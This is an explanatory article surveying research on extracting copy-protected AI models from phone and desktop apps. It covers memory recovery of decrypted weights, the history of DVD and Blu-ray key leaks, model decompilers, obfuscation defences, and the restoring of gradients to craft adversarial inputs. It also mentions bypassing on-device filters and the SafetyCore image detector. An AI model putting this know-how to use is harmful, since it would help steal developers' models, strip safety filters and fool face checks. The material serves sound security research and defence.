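# Extracting Copy-Protected AI Models from Downloadable Software

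## What a downloadable AI application contains and who attacks it

Copy protection for AI models is meant to let people run a model on their own computers and phones without being able to copy or alter it. Developers need it when they put a trained model inside an application that runs on the user's machine. Engineers call this an on-device model. An open-weight model can also run on the user's machine, but its developer publishes it for anyone to download and change, so it doesn't need copy protection. Film studios, game publishers and console makers have faced the same problem for decades. They use digital rights management (DRM), which consists of technical measures that control how a customer can use or copy a digital work after delivery.

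On-device models are now common. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the Chrome browser tests the user's graphics hardware and then downloads a version of Gemini Nano, a small language model, with roughly 2 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The installed files take up about 4 GB, as Kerns reported in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026), and some users were annoyed that the browser had downloaded them without asking. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on its devices and a separate one that runs on its servers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for flagship phones at roughly 4 billion parameters of 4 bits each, or 2 GB.

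Most research on protection concerns much smaller models. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. The models they recovered were no larger than 20 MB and did jobs such as recognising faces and reading identity cards. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, found that most security research still dealt with image classification.

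### What arrives on the device

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a set of numbers X, by a large table of numbers W, then applies some lighter arithmetic to the product XW and passes on the result. The numbers in all these tables are the weights, and training finds good values for them. The architecture is the number, size and order of the layers. The weights and architecture together make up the model, which is data in a file and can't run on its own.

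The inference engine is the program that reads the file and does the multiplying. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Many app developers use a public engine, such as Google's TensorFlow Lite or Apple's Core ML, and its matching file format. Ordinary application code around the engine turns a photograph or a sentence into numbers, turns the answer back into a label or text, and may check a licence. The application may also include filters. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on controlled ways of giving people access to AI, mentions a text generator with a second model that classifies the output and blocks some of it. When such a filter runs on the user's machine, the user controls it too, and someone who can get the text before it reaches the filter doesn't need to fool the filter.

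Developers usually distribute the same application to every user, so an attacker who extracts the model from one copy has the model in every identical copy. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), a paper on disguising models, treats it as realistic that a developer trains one model and distributes an identical application to all users. The same model can also appear in different products. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted face-detection model in 77 different apps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a study of the models inside Apple's operating systems, compared 22 model files from an iPad release with their iPhone counterparts and found every pair byte-for-byte identical.

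The alternative is to keep the model on a server. The phone then collects the input, sends it over the internet and displays the result. Huang and colleagues list privacy, shorter delays and the ability to work without a connection as advantages of running the model locally, where the data stay on the device. But the developer gives up the control that a server operator has to count requests, turn a customer away, tighten a filter or quickly withdraw the model. Zhou, Li and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) that a local attacker can also see the code, parameters, memory and intermediate results of the computation, none of which a cloud service exposes.

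### The customer as attacker

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to turn readable data, the plaintext, into something that looks like noise. The method is usually public. Anyone who has the key can reverse the process, but against a good modern cipher nobody without it has a practical way to do so. In the textbook situation, a sender and a recipient share a key that an eavesdropper doesn't have.

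With DRM, the customer is both the recipient, since the film has to play for those who paid, and the person who might copy it. The studio therefore delivers the encrypted film and its key together, and relies on the player to hide the key from the customer. An encrypted model has the same problem, because an ordinary processor cannot compute XW from an encrypted W. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, includes them among the proposed defences, but their computational overhead is high. In the usual design, the weights are decrypted somewhere on the customer's machine.

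Security researchers call this attacker the man at the end. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) describes someone with full control of the system, who can inspect and alter both the stored software and its internal state as it runs. Here that person is the device owner, who can pause the program, examine its memory, run it inside a simulated computer and start again after every mistake. Unlike a burglar at a data centre, the owner faces no guards or alarms and loses only time when an attempt fails.

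That is why protections of this kind are usually meant to make an attack slow and expensive rather than to stop it outright. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) applies an economic test, under which a protection is effective if it saves at least as much income as it costs to deploy. Delaying an attack can be enough to meet that test. The test suits a product that earns most of its money early, or a model that its developer soon replaces. It suits a model much less well when the main concern is the harm a single extracted copy could do, because delay only postpones that harm.

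Some attackers, such as fraudsters, may want to interfere with the model on somebody else's phone. Huang and colleagues consider this kind of attack much harder because it requires control over the victim's device or inputs, whereas anyone can install the application on their own phone and take it apart.

### Four aims

Some attackers want to use the model without paying. They can let the application decrypt the weights as usual, provided they have a licence it accepts. Sun and colleagues found that developers who bought recognition software from specialist firms often shipped the licence file unprotected inside their app. In 60 cases several apps carried the same licence, and one licence turned up in 12 apps. The researchers took this sharing as a sign of probable misuse, though some of it may be innocent, since one company can own several apps. One vendor charged between $50,000 and $200,000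 a year for a licence for offline use.

Copying the weights gives the attacker more, since a copied model can go into other products and needs no licence at all. For a competitor the gain is the cost of development. The same researchers put that at about $772,000 for a face-recognition model: $725,000 for five engineers over a year, and the rest for labelling images, storage and computing. It is a rough figure and nearly all of it is salaries. The copy does not have to be exact, either. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the accuracy of the copy on test tasks falls short of the original's by no more than a chosen margin δ:

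Acc(copy) ≥ Acc(original) − δ

A third aim is to alter the model. Owners may change their own copy, for instance to remove a restriction, or an attacker may change a model and get it onto other people's devices. Huang and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser with a hidden backdoor, which behaves normally until it is shown a sign that carries the attacker's mark. The change can be small. On a test device, Agyemang and colleagues edited 16 bytes in the weights of an Apple model that predicts the user's interactions, which reversed the model's answer on 7 of 8 trial inputs and produced a tie on the eighth.

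The last aim is to study the model and find inputs that fool it, called adversarial examples. An attacker could use them to get past a face check, for example. Sun and colleagues counted 872 apps with models for liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, and more than 100 apps that used on-device models for banking and loans. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small change to an input will change the answer most, instead of having to guess. On-device models normally don't support this calculation, but Huang and colleagues describe a tool, REOM, that converts them back into a form that does.

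Attackers can also sometimes succeed by guessing. Agyemang and colleagues put zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen, into messages for Apple's filter of unwanted texts. This changed the Indian English version's verdict on 13 of 20 messages, though that is a small sample. The attack doesn't require reading the model's weights or touching the phone, since a stranger can send the messages by text.

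Apple's devices have a safeguard that makes AI models harder to alter but does not stop attackers from copying them. Many of the system's models sit on a storage volume that the device checks against a digital signature at start-up. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and it stops matching if anyone changes the data. Agyemang and colleagues report that an attacker with administrator rights on a normal device can read every model file but cannot write to that volume. Their own 16-byte edit required a jailbroken device, one with Apple's restrictions removed. Of the 1,137 model files and bundles they collected, 368 exposed parameters in plaintext. That count relies partly on an automated test, and 43 of the 281 data files it flagged would fail a stricter version. The signature check also does not stop attacks that use zero-width spaces.

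A defence against one attack may also fail to stop another. Scrambling the descriptive text in a model file makes the model harder to study, but Sun and colleagues observe that a thief can still reuse it. Even if the weights are well encrypted, an attacker can use the model without paying if the licence stored with them is unprotected.

Research has focused mostly on model copying and offers little help to a developer whose main fear is that someone will fool a face check. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that model theft accounted for about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defences. Inputs that fool a model accounted for roughly a third of the attack papers, but none of the defences addressed them. The absence of defences depends on what one counts, since Huang and colleagues report that three tools for disguising models have some effect against such inputs. They report that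 the protected-hardware designs they list hinder only theft.

### A film, a game and a model

Playing a film reveals all of it. The picture and sound must leave the player in a form that people can see and hear, however strong the encryption on the disc or stream, so a camera and microphone can record them. The recording may lose some quality, but only one person has to make it once.

A game is largely code that must execute, which gives the publisher more ways to protect it. Programmers can scatter checks through the code so that a plain copy of the files won't run until the copier finds and disables the checks. Recording the screen produces only a video of someone playing, not a playable copy. The publisher can also keep part of the game on a server, so the files on the customer's machine are incomplete.

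A model is easier to protect than a film in one respect, because people can use it without seeing its contents. Each answer is calculated from millions or billions of weights and reveals very little about any of them. The closest equivalent to recording a film off the screen is distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers to many questions and produces an imitation.

On the user's machine, a model is passive data, like a film. It is mostly one large block of numbers, read by a comparatively small and often publicly documented program called an engine. An ordinary network uses every layer to produce each answer, so the engine needs all of the weights in usable form. A game's publisher can tie its checks to code the player needs. A model's weights do not depend on the vendor's application in that way, although researchers have tried to build models that work properly only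 with a secret key. Someone who has the unencrypted weights and the architecture can discard the application, including its licence check and filters, and load the model into a standard engine. More than 81% of the apps that Sun and colleagues studied contained models that an attacker could use directly. One exception was a malware detector whose developer had encrypted the list of features the model expects as input, but the researchers recovered that list too.

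A copied model can also work despite small errors in its weights. Developers routinely round weights to 4 bits to fit a model on a phone, and the model still works, whereas one wrong instruction can crash a game. This tolerance doesn't extend to deliberately chosen errors, as the 16-byte edit showed. Later updates also do little to stop copying. According to Google, Chrome replaces Gemini Nano with a complete new download when a new version comes out, and deletes the model when disk space runs short. Neither step affects a copy that someone has already moved elsewhere.

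Developers protect the model in several layers. They encrypt the model file so that it can't be read directly from the disk. They also compile the model into machine code or obfuscate it, rewriting it to be harder to understand without changing how it works. Because the application needs the decryption key, they may use white-box cryptography, which is encryption software designed to hide its key even from someone who watches it run. Licence checks control who can start the program, and anti-tamper software is designed to detect or resist attempts to analyse or modify it. Developers can also use a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine. It has little memory and runs models slowly, so some designs keep only part of the computation inside and send the rest, disguised, to the ordinary processor. Even with these protections,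 a customer can collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. Once a copy is in circulation, the developer has to rely on legal action and on watermarks, which are hidden marks that show where a model came from.

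## Encrypted model files and recovery from memory

The simplest of these protections is for the developer to encrypt the model file before packaging the app. An attacker can wait for the app to decrypt the model instead of attacking the cipher, which is rarely the weak point. Apple, for example, uses AES, a public standard that nobody has published a practical way to break.

### From installation to inference

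An encrypted model reaches the phone either inside the app's package or as a separate download. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained a machine-learning library but no model, and concluded that these must fetch their models later. The phone's storage holds the model only in encrypted form. The decryption key may be hidden in the app's code, or the app may get it from a server. Some commercial recognition software checks the app's licence before it releases the key.

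When the user first needs the model, the app reads the encrypted file, decrypts it with the key and writes the plaintext into memory. The engine then reads the architecture from the plaintext and prepares the weights for the processor, which can mean making a second copy for the graphics chip. The engine no longer needs the key, but it uses the weights for every answer. When the app has finished with the model, it releases the memory. Unless the programmer made the app overwrite that memory first, the weights stay there until other data replaces them.

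| Stage | Key | Readable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Installed, not yet opened | On the device only if the developer packed it with the app | None |
| Loading the model | In memory | In memory, as decryption proceeds |
| Inference | No longer needed | In memory |
| Model closed | On the device if the app keeps it for next time | In memory until something overwrites them |

Static extraction means recovering a model from the stored files without running the application. Encryption prevents this if the attacker can't find the key in the same package. Dynamic extraction means running the application and taking the model from memory after the application decrypts it. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the cipher. White-box cryptography can make the key harder to find, but it still produces plaintext weights that an attacker can take from memory.

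### Why engines keep the weights decrypted

A developer could try to shorten the exposure by decrypting each layer just before the engine needs it and wiping it straight afterwards. With a large language model, the amount of data makes this very slow. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each takes up

8 × 10⁹ × 4 bits = 32 × 10⁹ bits = 4 GB

Language models write text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the engine normally has to finish one before it starts the next. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, whereas some other designs use only a selection. The engine therefore goes through the whole 4 GB again for each token, and at 20 tokens a second it reads

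4 GB × 20 per second = 80 GB per second

That is close to the most an ordinary laptop's memory can deliver. The fast memory inside the processor holds only a tiny fraction of 4 GB, so it can't keep the weights from one token to the next.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that runs language models in the protected part of an Arm processor, provides a decryption speed for comparison. On a small single-board computer, the system decrypted a model of 8 billion weights at 8 bits each, or 8 GB, in 0.9 seconds, which is about 9 GB per second. At that speed, decrypting the 4 GB model in the example would take about 0.45 seconds, so an engine that decrypted the whole model for each token could produce at most about two tokens per second, a tenth of the target. Reading the encrypted file from storage each time would be slower still, because the board's storage supplied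 only about 2 GB per second. These figures come from a single board. A desktop processor with more cores would decrypt faster, though its owner would also expect more tokens per second.

Decrypting the model once takes little time by comparison. In the basic setup that Wang and colleagues set out to improve, preparing the model took 11.6 seconds, and decryption accounted for less than a tenth of that. It makes sense for an engine to decrypt the model at the start and keep the plaintext.

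Decryption time is a weak reason to keep small models in plaintext in memory. The largest model that Sun and colleagues recovered from a phone app was 20 MB. The same board could decrypt it in about two milliseconds, so an app could decrypt a model of that size again for every photograph. Apps keep such models in plaintext mainly for convenience, because public engines are designed to load a complete, readable model.

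Even if decryption were instant, the processor would still need each layer in plaintext for a moment, and an attacker could collect the layers one by one. Decrypting in small pieces makes this more laborious, but keeping the plaintext from the device's owner entirely requires special hardware, such as a trusted execution environment.

### DVD and Blu-ray

Film studios ran into the same difficulty with the DVD, which went on sale in 1996 with encryption called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each licensed manufacturer received a secret player key. Every disc had its own disc key and stored about 400 encrypted copies of it, one for each player key. A player decrypted the copy that matched its key, then used the disc key to unlock the film. A leak from any one manufacturer would therefore open every disc.

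In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that made unencrypted copies of films on DVD. They had found a player key in PC software whose maker had failed to hide it properly. The studios could have left that key's entry off future discs, but this would have shut out the software's honest users and would not have helped for long. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, and within weeks cryptographers had found flaws in the cipher that let a home computer work out a disc's key without any player key.

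The designers of the next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), corrected both mistakes. AACS protected Blu-ray and its short-lived rival, HD DVD, from 2006. It used AES with 128-bit keys, and nobody broke the cipher. Players held their own sets of keys, and each disc carried a block of data from which a player could calculate the key it needed. The licensing body could shut out a compromised player without disabling the others by changing the block on new discs.

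In December 2006 a programmer who used the name muslix64 published a tool that decrypted HD DVDs for anyone who supplied the right keys, and hobbyists soon began to find those keys in the memory of PC players. In February 2007 one of them found a key that worked on every disc released up to then. The licensing body responded in April by withdrawing the keys of the affected software, whose users had to install an update before they could play new films. Discs that the withdrawn keys could not unlock came out in May, but hobbyists had already published a key for them. Films on older discs could still be decrypted, since nobody can change the data on a disc already sold.

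Replacing keys still helped film studios, because they released new films every week and each replacement could protect some of them for a while. It helps a model developer less, because changing the key after a model has been taken protects only later versions. Film pirates wanted keys because one key could open many discs, but someone who wants a model is usually after a single file and can take the decrypted file directly.

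### The first large study of Android apps

The best-known measurement of how developers protect models on phones, by Sun and colleagues, is now several years old. It covered 46,753 apps from Google Play (12,711) and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App (2,192) and 360 Mobile Assistant (31,850). A static tool searched each package for machine-learning libraries and model files and identified 1,468 apps, about 3% of the total.

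The tool then had to decide whether a model file was encrypted. It used entropy, a measure of how evenly the different byte values occur in a file:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i, from 0 to 255. If all 256 values are equally common, H reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte. Good encryption produces output very close to that. Ordinary model files contain patterns, and most of those from the 360 store scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the limit at 7.99. Compressed files also score high, so the tool excluded them by file type. The test does not distinguish good encryption from bad, and it ignores other protections, so an app with an obfuscated but unencrypted model counted as unprotected.

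By this measure, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unprotected, and anyone could copy those models by downloading and unpacking the app. The other 866 used encryption. In their conference slides, Sun and colleagues report encrypted models in 47 of 178 apps on Google Play (26%), 78 of 159 at Tencent (49%) and 741 of 1,131 at 360 (66%). The choice of software supplier may partly explain the differences between stores. More than 79% of the apps that used the engine of SenseTime, a company that sells face recognition, had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of those that used Google's TensorFlow. Some suppliers included encryption in the library they sold, so the app developer had little to do.

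For the encrypted models, the researchers built a second tool that ran each app on their own phone and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They kept the tool simple to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no great skill, and they allowed two hours per app. To check a result, they tested whether ordinary software could read the recovered data as a model and whether its size matched that of the encrypted file. Where they didn't know the format, they relied on size alone, which is weaker evidence. They did this for three of the 15 recovered models that they list individually.

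Of those 15 models, 12 were in memory that the app was about to free without erasing. Extra layers of encryption made little difference. A lending app had encrypted its identity-card model, packaged it with others and encrypted the package again, but the models still appeared in memory unencrypted. In another app, the developer had also encrypted the decryption code. The tool's standard method failed on that app, but a search of the app's entire working memory found the model.

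The paper's 66% extraction rate applies only to apps in which the researchers got the encrypted model to run, though readers often take it to cover all apps that used protection. The researchers tried 82 of the 866 apps with encrypted models. In 53 of those they never got the model to run, often because the app demanded a local phone number or bank account. They recovered the model from 18 of the other 29, which is 62%, although the paper prints 66%. Those 18 are 22% of the apps they tried and about 2% of all those with encrypted models. The failures are weak evidence about the quality of the encryption, since most happened before the app had decrypted anything.

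The second figure, "347 apps (43%)", is the number of apps that carried the same encrypted models as the 18. The researchers didn't run all 347, but counted them as affected because the extracted weights are the same in each. The denominator here is the 866 apps with encrypted models, and 347 is 40% of that, not 43%. The sample was also not typical, because for the Chinese stores the researchers deliberately chose apps with widely shared models so that each success would cover more apps.

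The researchers notified 12 large vendors and heard back from five. One vendor had not known that its models could leak. Another knew and was waiting for hardware that could keep an encrypted model safe.

### Later extraction studies

*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses an app's model without extracting it. In a typical app, the machine-learning code sits in a separate library, which the rest of the app calls through a few functions. The tool finds these functions, works out the order in which the app calls them, and calls them itself with the researchers' picture or recording in place of the user's. The app then checks its valid licence, decrypts the model and returns an answer as usual.

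The researchers started from 427,471 free apps on Google Play in September 2021 and identified 2,207 that ran machine learning on the phone. They tested 1,511 and got meaningful results from 1,250, or 82.73%. Unusual file formats offered little protection. The same approach worked on 88.43% of the 821 apps that used their own formats, because the attacker never has to read the file.

The 82.73% measures something different from the 62% in the earlier study. Ren and colleagues counted a success when they could use the model freely on their own inputs, even if the weights never left the app. That access is enough to put the app on a server and offer its answers to others, or to try thousands of altered images until one gets past a face check, but not to put the model into a different product or retrain it.

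They also tested the older detection tool on a new sample of 304 apps. About 15% of those it flagged did not use machine learning, compared with the 3% its makers had found. The count of 1,468 apps may therefore be somewhat too high.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested extraction for *THEMIS*, a tool that adds watermarks to models in finished apps and must first extract them. They searched 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in the TensorFlow Lite format. These apps contained 1,345 plaintext models, all of which they extracted, and 21 encrypted ones. They recovered 19 of the encrypted models (90.48%) from memory, while the method of Sun and colleagues recovered seven of the same 21.

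The gap partly reflects what counts as a usable model. The older method often produced a model without the description of its inputs and outputs, which the newer tool collects while the app runs. The newer tool failed where developers had used decryption functions that it didn't recognise. The 90% figure is a rough indication at best, because the sample had only 21 encrypted models. The small share of encrypted models, 1.5%, doesn't mean that developers had become more careless since the earlier study, because it counts models instead of apps and covers only one format. The search also relied on the usual file names, so it could have missed an encrypted model with an unusual one.

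Researchers have also reported extracting the model from SafetyCore, an Android service that detects sensitive images, and using it to get around the detection.

Some models can be hard to steal even when a study reports a high overall success rate. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues call theft of on-device models "far from trivial" because some developers write their own encryption routines and engines, which an attacker has to understand before the recovered data is useful. The automated tools work best on common formats and popular engines. An attacker who wants one valuable model can spend weeks on it instead of two hours, but none of these studies measured how much the extra time would help.

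There is also very little evidence on language models. The only attack on large language models in the survey targets a design that splits the model between protected and ordinary hardware, not an encrypted file in an app. No study in this line of work has reported what share of apps with encrypted language models would be vulnerable to extraction. The same principle still applies, and Wang and colleagues assume that a language model is exposed in memory if its developer has encrypted only the file. The model's size is unlikely to help the developer much, since 4 GB of weights is easy to notice in a phone's memory and not difficult to copy.

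### Apple's Core ML encryption

Apple provides app developers with built-in encryption for models that run on Core ML, its inference engine. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026), a security consultant's account of his attempt to break this encryption, describes how it works. Apple's development software compiles the model, encrypts it with AES using a 128-bit key and uploads the key to an Apple server. The user downloads the encrypted model with the app or separately. When the user first opens the app, the device fetches the key from the server and stores it in signed form. FairPlay, Apple's DRM system, handles both the key and the decryption, and Apple has heavily obfuscated the code involved.

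The main advantage over many of the Android designs is that the package does not contain the key, so someone who unpacks the app gets only the encrypted file. Pastuszak extracted this file but couldn't read the model. He then examined how the device requests the key from Apple's server and stores the reply, but obfuscation prevented him from obtaining the key. An unencrypted Core ML model is much easier to reuse. An attacker can copy it from the package and, with some reverse engineering, make it work in another app on Apple's devices. Developers have to opt in to encryption, which requires an internet connection the first time the app launches.

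Pastuszak did manage to use the encrypted model by attaching a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a running program, to the app on his own device. He used the debugger to call the app's prediction function with inputs of his choice, and the app returned the model's answers. FairPlay had decrypted the model for a legitimate app, as Apple intended, but it did not control who supplied the inputs. Ren and colleagues exploited the same gap on Android. An attacker can use it to refine adversarial examples by trial and error or to collect answers for training an imitation of the model.

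It is less clear whether the weights themselves are safe. Pastuszak does not describe trying to copy them from memory after decryption, which is how most of the Android models were extracted. His failure to obtain the key is encouraging for Apple, but it comes from one consultant's project, and hobbyists opened AACS discs without breaking the cipher.

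## Compiled and obfuscated models, and their decompilation

An attacker who finds a decrypted model in memory usually finds it in a public format that ordinary software can open. Some developers make the model harder to use by compiling it into machine code, so that the app contains no model file. Others obfuscate it, so that only the app's own modified engine can use the file. In both cases the weights remain on the device in usable form, but the attacker has to work out where each one belongs in the model.

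### From network to machine code

Most phone apps run their models with a general engine, which reads the model file and calls a ready-made routine for each layer. A deep-learning compiler instead reads the file in advance, on the developer's computer, and writes a program that runs only that network. The chipmaker NXP includes a version of Facebook's compiler, Glow, in its development kit for small processors. Developers use these compilers mainly to make the program faster and smaller, but a side effect is that the program is hard to read.

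Compilers treat a network as a series of operators, each of which is a standard mathematical step. The convolution, common in image recognition, slides a small grid of weights (the filter) across the image and adds up products at each position:

output[i][j] = Σᵤ Σᵥ input[i+u][j+v] × filter[u][v]

Another operator, ReLU, often follows and replaces negative results with zero. The compiler merges the two into one routine. It also computes in advance anything that doesn't depend on the user's input, and reorders the weights. It may store the first weight of eight filters side by side, then the second weight of each, rather than one filter after another, so that the processor can handle eight at once. The finished program has no list of layers, connections or dimensions, since the processor doesn't need one.

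The code that surrounds the weights can be quite short. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that VGG16, an image-recognition network with 138 million weights, compiled to about 5,700 machine instructions with Glow and about 40,000 with TVM, another widely used compiler. The two programs compute the same thing but look very different, so an attacker can't just search for a familiar sequence of instructions.

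### What a decompiler has to recover

An ordinary decompiler turns machine code into something like the C programming language. It turns a compiled network into long nested loops of arithmetic, which are little help to an analyst. A model decompiler must produce a description that standard AI software can load, so it has to recover the operators, their dimensions, the connections between them and the weights.

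Decompiling a model is in one respect easier than decompiling a game, because developers build networks from a limited stock of operators with exact definitions. ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, had 174 operators in 2022. A game's code can do anything its programmers thought of, and is very hard to turn back into source code that will compile again.

A decompiler can identify an operator by symbolic execution, which means running its code with symbols in place of numbers to get a formula. The formula for a convolution is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, and the formula for ReLU contains a maximum, however the compiler changes the loops. A fully connected layer, in which every input affects every output, is also a sum of products, but its code has two nested loops, while a convolution has at least four.

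The number of times each loop repeats gives many of the dimensions, and others follow by arithmetic. Suppose a convolution takes an input of width In, adds P zeros at each edge, and moves a filter of width F in steps of S. The width of its output, with the division rounded down, is

Out = ⌊(In + 2P − F) / S⌋ + 1

If the input is 224 wide, the filter 3, the padding 1 and the output 112, the step must be 2.

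The decompiler infers that two routines are connected when one writes its results to the memory addresses where the other reads its input. A single run on a meaningless image is enough to find these connections, because an ordinary network sends every input through all its layers. Once the decompiler knows an operator's type and dimensions and the order in which the compiler stored the weights, it can read the weights from memory and restore their usual order.

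### How well decompilation works

*DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a decompiler based on symbolic execution, tested on three small image classifiers with between 6,000 and 3.4 million weights. The researchers compiled these with Glow and TVM for three types of processor, which gave 15 programs. The decompiler recovered the right architecture from all 15, and the recovered models predicted the same label as the originals on each of 10,000 test inputs. It could handle 59 of the 70 operators in a collection of 37 popular models, enough to cover 30 of the models completely, though the researchers did not decompile all 30.

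They then extracted a classifier from an NXP circuit board and used the copy to design images that would fool the original. These images cut the original's accuracy from 88.4% to 11.4%. Images with changes of the same maximum size, but designed without access to the model, cut it only to 57.3%.

Liu and colleagues worked with larger networks and more compilers, but only on x86, the processor type found in most PCs. They used eight versions of TVM, Glow and Microsoft's NNFusion. Their tool, BTD, recognises operators with a trained classifier, then uses symbolic execution to find the dimensions and weights. It produced correct models from 59 of 65 programs. The researchers checked the recovered models by recompiling them and comparing their labels and confidence scores with those of the originals, using 100 images for each image classifier.

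All six failures involved one network, ResNet18. An experienced user could quickly fix three of them. The other three occurred because TVM had stored about 73,000 weights of a single layer in an order that the tool didn't handle, though someone who knew the layout could correct this.

BTD may not do as well on an unfamiliar compiler. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *NeuroDeX* that 57.9% of the classifier's training data for TVM, and 18.3% for Glow, also appeared in its test data. When they removed the overlap and retrained the classifier, it recognised operators poorly in programs from other compiler versions. Li and colleagues were presenting a competing tool, but the overlap is a concrete flaw. It mainly weakens the claim that the method generalises, since the 59 recovered models did behave like the originals.

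NeuroDeX uses a language model to identify what each operator computes from its decompiled code, so it needs no training for each compiler version. In tests on 96 programs, it recovered nearly identical models from the 88 with ordinary weights, after correcting some errors. The other eight had quantized (rounded) weights, as many phone models do, and the models recovered from them were only similar to the originals. These models' first answer was right 72% of the time on average, and the right answer was among their first five 86% of the time.

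Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a large language model, and VGG16 has only about a thirtieth as many weights as a 4-billion-parameter language model made for phones. Size alone probably wouldn't stop a decompiler, since large language models repeat much the same layer many times, but the hardware might. Both teams excluded programs for graphics chips and AI accelerators, partly because analysts lacked the basic tools for reading such code. They also assumed that nobody had obfuscated the program.

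### Disguising the model

Obfuscation can also start from the model instead of the code. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, describe a tool that alters a TensorFlow Lite model and its engine together, using five disguises:

- It gives every layer a random name. The ten test models had 510 layers, which the original files labelled with 50 operator names and the disguised files with 510.
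- It moves the weights out of the model file and into the engine's code.
- It replaces the true dimensions of each layer's output with false ones.
- It adds connections that do nothing.
- It adds layers that do nothing.

The modified engine ignores the false information, so the answers stay the same. The researchers found no difference on 1,000 random inputs. The disguised models took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory, and the software grew by 3 to 60 MB, depending on the model.

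The researchers then tried five existing tools. Three convert models to other formats, one reads the model file directly, and one looks for a similar public model. Each tool succeeded on at least eight of the ten models before obfuscation and on none afterwards. Random names alone stopped the first four tools, even though a new name doesn't change what a layer does. This suggests that those tools were fragile, which makes their failure weaker evidence that the obfuscation is strong. The researchers expected that a person could still analyse the modified engine with considerable manual effort. They advised developers to obfuscate the engine's code as well, for which commercial products exist.

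A year later, the lead author, Mingyi Zhou, and other colleagues attacked the disguised models by observing them as they ran (*DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). However the file disguises the weights, the engine must assemble the correct ones before it can multiply by them, and the tool copied them at that point. To find false layers, it replaced each layer in turn with one that passed its input through unchanged. If the model's answer stayed the same, the layer was a decoy. The tool recovered 98.76% of the weights and told real layers from decoys in 99.89% of cases. Processing a model took between 5 and 20 minutes.

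Their new defence, DynaMO, keeps many of the original weights, though not all, out of memory. It picks pairs of layers at random, multiplies the weights W₁ of the earlier layer by a random number a and divides those of the later layer, W₂, by the same number. The two changes cancel out:

(W₂ / a)(a W₁) X = W₂ W₁ X

This still works with a ReLU in between, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplying by a positive factor *a* before or after that step gives the same result. Some phone models use a version of ReLU that also caps large values. For these, *a* must be between 0 and 1, and DynaMO must apply a second cap afterwards. DynaMO also has the decoy layers do some of this scaling, so that removing one changes the model's output.

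Against DynaMO, the same attack recovered only 52.52% of the weights and recognised almost none of the decoys. The disguised models took about 1% longer to run than the originals on a phone and about 4% longer on a workstation. They used about 28% more memory. But Zhou and colleagues had designed the attack before the defence, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the scaling and looked for it.

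The 52.52% figure is also not a measure of theft, because it counts a scaled weight as a failure for differing from the original, even though the scaled network gives the same answers by the equation above. An attacker who copied all the scaled weights, including the decoys, and connected them correctly would have a working model. DynaMO makes this harder by obscuring what the layers do, and the attacker's tool identified them in only 57.60% of cases, but the copied weights are still usable.

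### Getting the gradients back

Even when a phone model is not obfuscated, TensorFlow Lite leaves out the calculation of gradients, which show how much the output would change if each weight or input changed slightly. An app that only runs the model does not need gradients, but developers need them to train or retrain a model, and attackers use them to design adversarial examples.

In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues tried to make it possible again to calculate gradients for these models. They collected 244 models from Google Play apps and tried to convert each one to ONNX and then to PyTorch, a framework that supports gradients. Existing converters worked on only 16 of them (6.6%). Many conversions failed because the models had been adapted for phones, with changes such as whole-number weights and operators that PyTorch doesn't have.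 The researchers' tool, REOM, removes or translates the parts that cause these failures, and it converted 92.6% of the models. In most cases the outputs were almost identical to the original's.

Attackers had previously searched for a similar public model, designed deceptive inputs for it, and hoped they would also fool the target. This worked 10.23% of the time. Attacks using the converted models worked 89.03% of the time, with changes to the input that were a hundred times smaller. Leaving out gradients had therefore given developers very little security.

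ModelObfuscator should resist this kind of conversion better, since it defeated the simpler converters in its own test. But an attacker can first remove the obfuscation by watching the model run. DynaMO's scaling doesn't prevent the attacker from calculating gradients either, once they have rebuilt the scaled network, because a network that computes the same function responds the same way to a change in its input.

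### Running the model without understanding it

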